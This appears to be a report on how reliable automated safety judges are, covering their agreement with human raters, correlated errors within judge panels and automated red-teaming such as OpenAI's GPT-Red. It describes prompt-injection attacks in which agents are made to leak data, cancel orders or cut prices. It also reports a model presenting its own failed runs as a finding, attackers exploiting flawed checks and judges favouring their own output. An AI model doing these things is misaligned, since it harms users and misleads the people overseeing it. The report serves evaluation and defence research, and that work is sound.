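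### Outputs from models under attack

A judge that agrees well with human raters on ordinary outputs may not do so in red-teaming. An attack can make a model write garbled or oddly phrased text unlike anything in the judge's validation set. Different models also have different styles, and some kinds of harm, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence. In toxicology terms, these outputs may fall outside the judge's applicability domain.

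*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) tested automated judges against 6,642 human-labelled outputs. Four open models received 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard red-teaming test set, both directly and through several automated attacks. People rated the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers then compared these labels with the verdicts of four judges: Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and HarmBench's own classifier.

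The paper compared the judges across attacks and models on 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges' results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests to 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Changing the threshold for calling an output harmful wouldn't have solved the problem. Given one harmful and one harmless output from Llama-3.1-8B, JailJudge would have scored the harmful one higher only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

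These results are alarming, but they apply to an unusually difficult set of outputs. The researchers first ran all the outputs through another classifier, StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it flagged, because most attacks fail and paying people to read thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. Of the 6,642 flagged outputs, people judged 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, so nearly four in five of these flags were false positives. Nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT passed, so the study can't show how often StrongREJECT passes harmful ones.

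The filter also affects the results for the other four judges. One classifier had already mislabeled every harmless output in the balanced set as harmful, and other judges are likely to make the same mistakes. If the set had included a normal share of plain refusals, the judges' accuracy would probably have been much higher. "Coin flip" fairly describes their accuracy on contested outputs, but not across a whole red-team exercise.

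In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having one researcher label every response. They ran one automated attack on two older Llama models, using 520 harmful requests for each. Of the 1,040 responses, the researcher labelled 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. The table shows how four of their eight automated evaluators did, with the reported rates calculated from the published counts.

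| Evaluator | Successes missed (of 48) | Other responses flagged (of 992) | Reported attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

All eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the responses, passing 918 and flagging 10. They disagreed on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. A judge can therefore be right about almost all responses and still be unreliable on the few that decide the result. The HarmBench classifier, for example, was right about 97% of the responses but missed 44% of the successes.

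OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 successes, but its reported rate is closer to the human figure than Llama Guard 3's because its 45 false positives more than offset the misses. Many of the false positives were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. A regulator who compared only overall rates with the human one would have preferred OpenAI Moderation, even though it was the worse judge.

The choice of judge also changed which model looked safer. Attacks succeeded about equally often on Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%) according to the human labels. The HarmBench classifier put Llama 2 at 4.4% and Llama 3 at 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation put them at 3.5% and 7.7%. Wan and colleagues treat the human labels as one reference point, not the truth, because one person assigned them all.

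The kappa of 0.79 for Llama Guard 3 is calculated from the counts in this table. The figure near zero comes from *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which collected human labels for 11,100 responses from 11 model configurations. This dataset also includes every response, whether or not a judge had flagged it, but it covers a far wider range of attacks, some over several turns of conversation. The most effective attack succeeded 59% of the time. The wider range of attacks may have made Llama Guard 3 less accurate, though the two teams may also have set it up differently.

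On the same 11,100 responses, the general model GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.76, which is as high as the agreement between many pairs of people. The labelling procedure may have raised this figure. One person scored each response, and two others reviewed it only if that score, GPT-4o's score and a DeepSeek model's score were more than two points apart on a ten-point scale. The reviewers couldn't see the models' scores. But if GPT-4o and the first person made the same mistake, the response was less likely to be reviewed, and the uncorrected mistake would count as agreement.

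How an output is written can also affect a judge's verdict. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of outputs could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that harmless-looking framing around harmful text can mislead judges, and misled LLM judges much more easily than a safety classifier.

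### Whose definition of harm?

Some judges disagree because they define harm differently. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others used a definition that came with someone else's dataset, classifier or set of instructions.

Automated judges can disagree about whether an output is harmful, as when a model answers a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. In Wan's experiment, two classifiers flagged a story like this for violence, while two other judges treated it as parody. The model had done roughly what the request asked, but it is hard to see who would be harmed. Wan and colleagues' labelling guide set different standards for different types of request. It counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if they wouldn't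 work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do damage. Another red team could reasonably choose different standards and get a different attack success rate.

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdicts even when the definition of harm stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with the same definition of harm. On the same set of DeepSeek V3 responses, the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Small changes in phrasing accounted for most of the variation. Some of the versions with the highest rates called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator".

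Most of this instability came from copyright, where the rate moved by 39.6 percentage points between versions. For chemical and biological requests it moved by only 4.3 points, so the problem may be smaller for the dangers that most worry regulators. Zhang had no human labels, so these results don't show whether the stable verdicts were correct.

Changing the safety definition itself may have less effect than expected. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information, but were "broadly unlikely" to change their evaluations when a safety definition departed from what they already treated as harmful. This weakens one of the main attractions of an LLM judge, which is that an operator like the shopping site can change its rule by editing a paragraph. If both findings hold for the site's judge, a trivial edit could change many verdicts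 while a real change of policy had little effect.

These differences persist among newer models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), five recent models graded the same 6,840 attempts, and the share they called harmful ranged from 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 66.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. These figures don't show which judge was right. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the safety research group FAR.AI compared its evaluator's judgments with people's. They agreed on 89.0% of 600 outputs from frontier models, but the evaluator missed 33% of the true failures in biology.

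### Government trials in ten languages

Singapore led two joint trials for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that compared LLM judges with human graders. The network is a group of government institutes from countries including Singapore, Japan, Britain, Canada and Kenya.

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier trial. The institutes gave Mistral Large and Gemma 2 the same prompts in ten languages, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable. People then checked its verdicts and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed with no more than 5%.

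The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to endorse the plan.

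Jailbreaks produced the most disagreements in every non-English language in which the institutes tested them. This fits the evidence that attacks make outputs harder to judge, but jailbreaks accounted for 251 of the 699 prompts, so they would have produced many disagreements anyway.

The differences between languages are hard to interpret because most languages had only a few graders and the work was split between institutes. The high figure for Japanese could mean that the judge was worse in Japanese, that the graders were stricter, or both. Graders also occasionally changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber testing, cites the trial as evidence that judges diverged materially from human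 experts in several languages.

The later trial tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, describe 156 tasks in each of nine languages that tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Two LLM judges read each agent's full record of reasoning, tool use and final answer. After feedback from the earlier trial, the organisers kept the judges' verdicts off the human graders' main sheet so that they wouldn't influence the graders. If seeing the verdicts influenced graders in the earlier trial, its disagreement rates are too low.

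One automated judge's verdicts differed from people's on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23% to 41%. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives averages of about 23% and 28%. The judges did only moderately better than a program that marked every run as a failure without reading it, which would have differed from people on roughly 35% of runs, because people passed about 46% of one agent's runs and 23% of the other's.

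The judges were more lenient than people in most languages, although both judges were stricter in Mandarin. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People failed these agents for going partway, while some judges passed them because they hadn't finished. In one case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still classified it as an outright refusal.

The institutes tested each combination of language and model only once, and one of the judges officially supported only English. Even so, UK AISI concluded that, for agents, LLM judges "cannot currently reliably replace human evaluators".

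### Correcting a reported rate

Researchers can correct an attack success rate measured with an automated judge if they know how often the judge errs in each direction. The four judges in Gao's study, for example, made opposite kinds of mistakes. Gao ran them on 596 outputs that three people had each labelled, and used the majority label as the reference.

The HarmBench classifier had a sensitivity of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it caught nearly all the harmful outputs, but about one in six of the outputs it flagged was harmless. Three LLM judges had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but sensitivity of only 0.06 to 0.65. All three were small open models, and Gao didn't refine their instructions, so a stronger model or better instructions might have caught more.

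Gao's published rates imply that 270 of the outputs were harmful and 326 harmless. The table compares the classifier with one of the LLM judges, Qwen2.5-7B. Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that a judge passes.

| | HarmBench classifier | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs flagged (of 270) | 263 | 47 |
| Harmless outputs flagged (of 326) | 52 | 3 |
| Reported attack success rate | 52.9% | 8.4% |
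| Sensitivity | 97.4% | 17.4% |
| Specificity | 84.0% | 99.1% |
| Corrected attack success rate | 45.3% | 45.3% |

Two developers could report attack success rates of more than 50% and about 8% from identical outputs.

The correction works by separating a judge's flags into harmful outputs that it caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

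Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect tests:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the classifier, the corrected rate is (0.529 + 0.840 − 1) / (0.974 + 0.840 − 1), or 45.3%. The LLM judge's figures also give 45.3%, the same rate that people found. These rates necessarily match because the error rates came from the same 596 outputs.

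Gao and Schwinn's team both suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but, as Gao acknowledges, doesn't correct for missed harm. It brings the classifier's rate down to 44%, close to the true figure of 45%, but moves the LLM judge's rate further from it, from 8.4% to 7.9%. Precision also changes with how common harm is, so a figure from one test may not apply to another.

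A corrected rate needs a margin of error because researchers only have estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula that combines the uncertainty in the new test with the uncertainty in the human-labelled sample. If each of Gao's judges graded 1,000 new outputs with the same true rate and made errors at the same rates as before, the basic version of that formula would give a corrected rate of 45% plus or minus 5 percentage points for the classifier, and 45% plus or minus 17 for the LLM judge. The LLM judge's margin is wider because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is only 0.165 for that judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small.

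People who labelled 596 of the new outputs by hand would get a margin of error of about 4 points without using a judge. Correcting for the judge's errors saves work only if researchers can reuse its error rates on later tests with fewer new labels each time.

The correction also doesn't work when a judge reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that monitor transaction-handling agents, concludes that a reported failure rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently labelled some of the outputs. A judge would report 0% whether the model never failed or the judge missed every failure.

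A judge's error rates can be reused on new outputs only if they stay the same. Lee and colleagues' method allows for a change in how common harm is, but not for a change in the judge's sensitivity or specificity. Gao's and Wan's results suggest that the HarmBench classifier's error rates can differ widely between datasets. It caught 97% of the harmful outputs in Gao's set, which HarmBench's developers had assembled to validate the classifier, but only 56% of the successful attacks in Wan's. It wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless outputs in Gao's set and fewer than 1% in Wan's. If Wan and colleagues had corrected the classifier's reported 3.2% with Gao's error rates, the formula would have given an attack success rate of minus 16%. Rounding that up to zero would have meant reporting no successful attacks, although the human grader had found 48.

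## Does agreement between several judges make a verdict more reliable?

Agreement between several judges makes a verdict somewhat more reliable, but much less so than if their errors were independent, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose the shopping site replaces its single judge with three, each of which misses 30% of fake reviews. If their misses are independent, a fake review will get past all three only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they always miss the same reviews, the figure stays at 30% and the two extra judges don't help.

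The result also depends on how the site combines the verdicts. If one flag is enough to reject a review, three independent judges would miss 2.7% of fake reviews, but the site would also reject every genuine review that any of them wrongly flags. Under majority vote, the panel would miss 21.6% of fake reviews, because a fake passes whenever at least two judges miss it. ICH M7 resembles the first rule, since an alert from either method prevents an automatic pass. Most research on panels of AI judges uses majority vote.

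The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for majority voting in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not and votes independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. The independence assumption is the doubtful one for AI judges.

### The effective number of judges

A formula from survey statistics, which Leslie Kish published in 1965, gives the number of independent judges that would carry as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated:

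effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × mean error correlation)

To find the error correlation, researchers mark each judge 1 on every item it got wrong and 0 on every item it got right, then correlate the marks for each pair of judges and take the average. A panel of k judges counts as k judges if this average is 0 and as one judge if it is 1.

The formula comes from how averaging reduces random error. Averaging k independent measurements divides their variance by k. Correlated measurements tend to be off in the same direction, so averaging them cancels less of the error and divides the variance only by the effective number.

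For nine judges with a mean error correlation of 0.391, the effective number of independent judges is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the effective number couldn't exceed 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, however large the panel.

### Nine models against a hundred people

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured that correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. The exact figures may not carry over to safety grading, which is a different task.

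| | Share of pairs correct |
|---|---|
| Average of the nine judges | 67.5% |
| Best single judge (Qwen3-32B) | 71.8% |
| Majority vote of all nine | 72.0% |
| Expected majority vote if errors were independent | About 94% |

The panel was only 0.2 percentage points better than its best member. On two other language datasets and a test of picking the better response, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. This comparison slightly understates the value of a panel, because a developer without human labels wouldn't know which judge was best. The panel beat its average member by 4.5 points.

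Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and were right on 90.9% of them, compared with 63.1% of the pairs on which they split. But unanimous verdicts were wrong about one time in 11, and they would have been wrong only about one time in 5,000 if the judges' errors had been independent.

Judges might fail together because some items are hard. Kohli tested this by grouping the pairs by how much people disagreed about them, and found that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with finer groups. Errors correlated almost as strongly between models from different companies (about 0.39) as between models from the same company (about 0.44), and the most closely correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60, came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors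 more alike. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges barely improved the result.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones across the three language datasets, about twice as many as the nine models provided. This estimate favours people because the human majority also defined the right answer, so a mistake that most people made would not have counted as one.

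### More accurate judges, more similar errors

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges: five small open models, each used with two styles of instructions. The mean correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. More accurate models may share even more of their errors.

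GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, which made the three together equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training, the correlation was 0.60. The majority verdict was right on 68% of these pairs, compared with 71% for the average judge.

Wrong reference labels could account for some of this correlation. When several accurate judges reject a bad label, they all appear to have made the same mistake. Suppose 4% of the labels are wrong, and each judge independently misjudges 4% of the pairs. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.46, even though their real errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels at random hardly changed the correlation among their ten open judges.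 But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the test doesn't rule out a larger effect on accurate judges.

Correlated votes can also make a small test look like a large one. Ten judges grading 100 pairs of responses cast 1,000 votes, but these aren't 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one part of their data and tested whether one set of responses was better than the other. The result was statistically significant in 79% of the draws when they counted every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they counted each pair once.

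Safety judges also make the same errors as each other. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges agreed almost unanimously on the responses to some harmful requests, but people consistently disagreed with their verdicts. The researchers also tested each judge on outputs that the other three had all got wrong. Three of the four judges were right on only 17%, 23% and 30% of these, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If their errors had been independent, their accuracy would have stayed about the same. Because the study filtered its outputs, shared errors probably look more common in it than they are in ordinary testing.

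### About 1.2 toxicology methods

ICH M7 requires two kinds of prediction, and the same formula can show how independent they are. The figures here are calculated from Amberg and colleagues' counts and are not a published result. Of the 1,668 mutagens for which both methods gave a clear answer, the rule-based method missed 733, the statistical method missed 833, and both missed the same 646.

These misses have a correlation of about 0.68, so the effective number of methods is 2 / (1 + 0.68), or about 1.2. The statistical method caught 80% of the mutagens that the rule-based method caught, but only 12% of those that the rule-based method missed. Wrong Ames results may have raised the correlation, as wrong labels may have for the AI judges. The calculation also covers only missed mutagens, while the AI studies count errors of every kind, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, regulators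 accepted a pair of methods that are far from independent.

### Pairing judges that fail in opposite ways

A developer might get more from two judges with opposite weaknesses. In Gao's study, the HarmBench classifier mostly raised false alarms, while the LLM judge Qwen2.5-7B mostly missed harm. Gao's totals don't show how often both judges flagged the same output, but they put bounds on how well the pair could have performed.

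| Rule for flagging an output | Harmful outputs flagged (of 270) | Harmless outputs flagged (of 326) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 263 | 52 |
| LLM judge flags it | 47 | 3 |
| Either flags it | 263 to 270 | 52 to 55 |
| Both flag it | 40 to 47 | 0 to 3 |

Neither way of combining the verdicts helps much. Accepting a flag from either judge gives almost the same result as the classifier alone, and requiring a flag from both gives almost the same result as the LLM judge alone. If people settled the disagreements correctly, no more than 7 harmful outputs would pass and no more than 3 harmless ones would stay flagged. But the judges would disagree on 265 to 285 of the 596 outputs, so people would have to read nearly half of them.

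The formula would still give this pair an effective number above two, because their errors rarely coincide. Ten judges that flipped coins would have an effective number of ten, because their errors would be uncorrelated. The effective number measures only how independent the errors are, so a regulator would also need each judge's sensitivity.

In Hossain and colleagues' results, panels with a higher effective number of judges were not always more accurate. Errors by a frontier model and a small open model correlated at only 0.07, so adding five open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled its effective number, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was right 93.3% of the time, with an effective number of just 1.4. On the safety pairs, however, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

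### Debate between judges

Judges can also exchange arguments before reaching a verdict. In Lin and colleagues' system, one small model, Qwen3-14B, first chooses five aspects of safety that matter for the response. It then acts as a critic that looks for violations, a defender that offers more innocent interpretations, and a judge that reads the exchange and scores the response.

Debate improved the verdicts. On the 11,100 responses, agreement with human labels (kappa) was 0.57 without debate, 0.70 after one round and 0.73 after three, then fell slightly with a fourth and fifth round. An earlier system that combined several judges reached only 0.55 with the same model. Three rounds cost more than three times as much as no debate, but less than half as much as asking GPT-4o once.

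Debate therefore brought a small model close to GPT-4o's 0.76, a figure that the labelling procedure may have raised, without overtaking it.

In a debate, unlike a vote, one participant can point out something that another has overlooked. But here the same model played every role, so if it doesn't recognise a set of instructions as dangerous, the critic probably won't object and the judge probably won't notice. Debate between different models might work better, but the correlations that Kohli and Hossain's team measured suggest that they would still miss many of the same problems. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend automated judges for triage and comparison, not as substitutes for human oversight when the stakes are high.

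### Judges that favour their own work

A judge may also share weaknesses with the model it is grading, or score that model's work more favorably than others'. This matters because developers often use their own models as graders, as Anthropic does when it uses a Claude model to grade Claude's political even-handedness.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on everyday tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. The models preferred their own output to better human work. People graded the work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, which provided a measure of quality independent of the models' preferences.

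Models can overlook flaws in their own tests too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. It set the output limit too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

A study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, reported in Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), found that greater capability didn't reduce models' preference for their own output and could increase it. But the size of the effect seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) had models score stories and found that they favoured their own family's stories only slightly.

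These results concern the quality of work, so they don't show whether a judge is more likely to pass harmful outputs from its own model family, which is the error a regulator would worry about most. Requiring a judge from another company would be a sensible precaution against self-preference, though Kohli's results suggest it wouldn't ensure independence.

### Sending disagreements to people

A panel may be most useful for deciding which outputs people should read. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, people who read only the 112 responses on which the eight evaluators disagreed would have found 39 of the 48 successful attacks. Llama Guard 3 missed only three successful attacks, so at most three of the other nine were missed by all eight evaluators, and the panel must have unanimously flagged at least six. Reading 11% of the responses would therefore have been enough to find at least 45 of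 the 48. This is a strong result, although it comes from a single attack on two older models.

Referring split verdicts to people would have taken much more human work in Kohli's study, where the judges disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 pairs. If people had judged all of those pairs correctly, they would have fixed 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The other 29 would have remained because all nine judges had given the same wrong answer.

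The number of hidden errors would probably have been higher on a yes-or-no question. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but on 22 of those they chose different wrong answers, and that disagreement would have prompted a review. When judges decide whether an output is harmful, there is only one wrong answer, so if they are all wrong, they all agree and nobody reviews the output.

Methods used in toxicology can also agree on a wrong result. A rule that called for expert review only when the methods disagreed would have passed 11 of the 36 strong mutagens in Fukuchi and colleagues' study.

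Escalation also can't show how many errors remain, because the remaining ones caused no disagreement. To estimate their number, people have to read a random sample of the outputs that every judge passed. If 1% of those outputs were harmful, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

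## Can automated red-teaming find what human testers find?

Automated red-teaming now finds more working attacks than human testers do, at least when the goal is set in advance and software can check whether an attack succeeded. There is far less evidence on how well it finds failures that nobody thought to specify or that only a specialist would recognise, and the tools' developers still rely on people to find many of those.

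Finding failures matters as much as grading them. A judge grades only the outputs that an attacker obtains, so even a perfect judge will miss a failure if the attacker never tries a prompt that causes it.

### How a model learns to attack

A well-documented example is GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys the outsider instead of its user. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how the attacker and its targets train against each other:

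1. The trainers take an ordinary task, such as a web search, and choose a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text.
2. They give GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent leak simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the target, reads the response and revises. When it is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits a final version.
4. Automated checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real outsider couldn't reach.
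5. The target does the task with the final attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the target earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.
6. Training adjusts both models to earn more reward, and the cycle starts again.

Because the targets keep improving, GPT-Red has to keep finding new attacks. Early versions trained against a single target often settled on a narrow group of attacks, so OpenAI switched to training against many targets at once. The final run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of OpenAI's recent production models.

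For many prompt-injection goals, a program can check whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether the agent sent a private file. Harmful content is harder to check. GPT-Red's reward for eliciting it is based on a rubric that measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible, so the reward depends on an automated judge's accuracy. Attackers trained with automated checks also exploit mistakes in those checks. In one practice task, the rules banned the target from using symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking code wrongly counted the reply as a violation.

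### 84% against 13%

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI rebuilt a public competition that the security company Gray Swan had held in late 2025. Each scenario fixed the user's request, the place where the attacker could plant text, and the harmful action the attacker had to cause. In one, an agent was checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker had to make it mark an email about a contract deadline as read. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

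Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, set out the conditions for the human competitors.

| | People in the competition | GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 464 participants with mixed experience, competing for $40,000 in prizes | One model trained for this work |
| Targets | 13 models under hidden names; GPT-5.1 joined only for the second main wave | GPT-5.1 |
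| Practice | Could read the agent's response and try again before submitting | Could query the target repeatedly before submitting |
| Success | The harmful action and, in most scenarios, no sign of it in the agent's reply | The harmful action; OpenAI doesn't mention the second condition |

The second condition made the competition much harder. Against the more robust models, only 24% to 46% of the attacks that produced the harmful action also passed the tests on the agent's reply. If OpenAI applied those tests to people but not to GPT-Red, removing them would raise the human figure from 13% to between 28% and 54%, still well below 84%. Unequal conditions also affected the comparison in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), where human competitors had to get the agent to complete both the user's task and the attacker's, while automated attacks needed only the attacker's.

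The meaning of the 13% is less clear. OpenAI's announcement presents it as a share of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues call it an average attack success rate and describe the human attacks as part of an existing dataset. These two measures can differ widely. In the competition as a whole, people succeeded in 3.2% of their attempts and with 12.8% of the attacks they submitted for judging. But the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, still failed at least once in 13 of its 37 scenarios (35%), and no other model had a lower share. The 13% is therefore probably the success rate of a typical human attack, and people working as a group would have broken GPT-5.1 in many more than 13% of scenarios.

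A regulator deciding whether to drop a human red team would want to compare GPT-Red's findings with everything the team found, or with what its best members found. Skill varied widely among the competitors. One participant wrote closely related attacks that worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios and against nine models. GPT-Red tends to tailor its attacks to one target, and attacks from an early training run often failed against other targets.

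Even so, GPT-5.5, a general model with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human result with a single attempt and no practice on the target. GPT-Red did much better than GPT-5.5, even when GPT-5.5 could practise too.

The published totals don't show whether GPT-Red succeeded in the scenarios where people succeeded. If it succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, the human successes could all fall within that 84% or, though this is very unlikely, within the 16% where GPT-Red failed. Neither the announcement nor the paper reports the overlap, which a regulator would need to know before giving up the human test.

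### Typing against scripting

An earlier comparison also favours automation, although people ran both the automated and the manual attacks. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a platform that challenges people to make protected models reveal secrets. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their work on it, compared with 47.6% when they did everything by hand.

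"Automated" here means that a person ran a script. In 187 of the 347 automated cases, the same person also worked on the challenge by hand. These mixed efforts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for pure automation. People may have switched methods when they found a challenge difficult, so the lower rate doesn't show that manual work reduced their success.

Some of automation's advantage probably reflects persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. Someone who writes a script has probably decided to keep going, while the manual group includes people who tried a few prompts and left. The researchers also used the number of requests to help decide which sessions were automated. People chose when to automate and had more reason to do so on hard challenges, so the two groups attempted different mixes of challenges.

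When people succeeded by hand, they took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation. One user solved a challenge on the twelfth attempt by presenting the request as a game. On another challenge, an automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, after hundreds of small changes in wording. Few people would have continued that long, and a program could do so only because the platform could check answers automatically.

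### Running the same attacks again

The most obvious advantage of automation is volume. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes an agent from Dreadnode, a security firm that also runs Crucible. An operator described the goals in plain language, and the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, reporting an 85% success rate. However, Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, and the agent used one model both to write the attacks and to judge whether they succeeded.

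Being able to repeat a test may matter more to a regulator. Developers update their models often, and few could afford to repeat a full human exercise each time. Human results are also hard to compare across exercises. Ji and Shea-Blymyer identify inconsistent testing and reporting as serious problems in *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*. An automated attacker can run the same scenarios against every new version. OpenAI did this with GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.3, and the attack success rate fell steadily to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

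Automated attackers should also improve along with the systems they test. When describing its defences for the Atlas browser, OpenAI argued that an attacker built from a frontier model benefits from every advance in reasoning and planning. Human testers have no comparable way to keep pace, though they can use the same models as assistants.

GPT-Red has also worked against a live system. After practising on a simulation, it attacked the AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its assigned goals, which included cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

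The strongest evidence that automated attacks cover what people find comes from GPT-5.6, which OpenAI trained on attacks from GPT-Red. When OpenAI replayed the human attacks from the 2025 competition dataset, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the only apparent success was a grading mistake. But people had written those attacks against older models, and contestants who could study GPT-5.6 might have found new ones.

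GPT-5.6 did less well on tests further from its training. OpenAI reports that it failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, the kind that a user types into a chat. On especially strong attacks and types of task that OpenAI had held back from training, its success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%, although noisy grading may explain some of the shortfall. A developer that trains a model against one attacker and then tests it with the same attacker will tend to overestimate the model's robustness. Ganguli and colleagues had a similar problem when they scored models with the same grader used to train them.

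### Hundreds of conversations with a biosecurity expert

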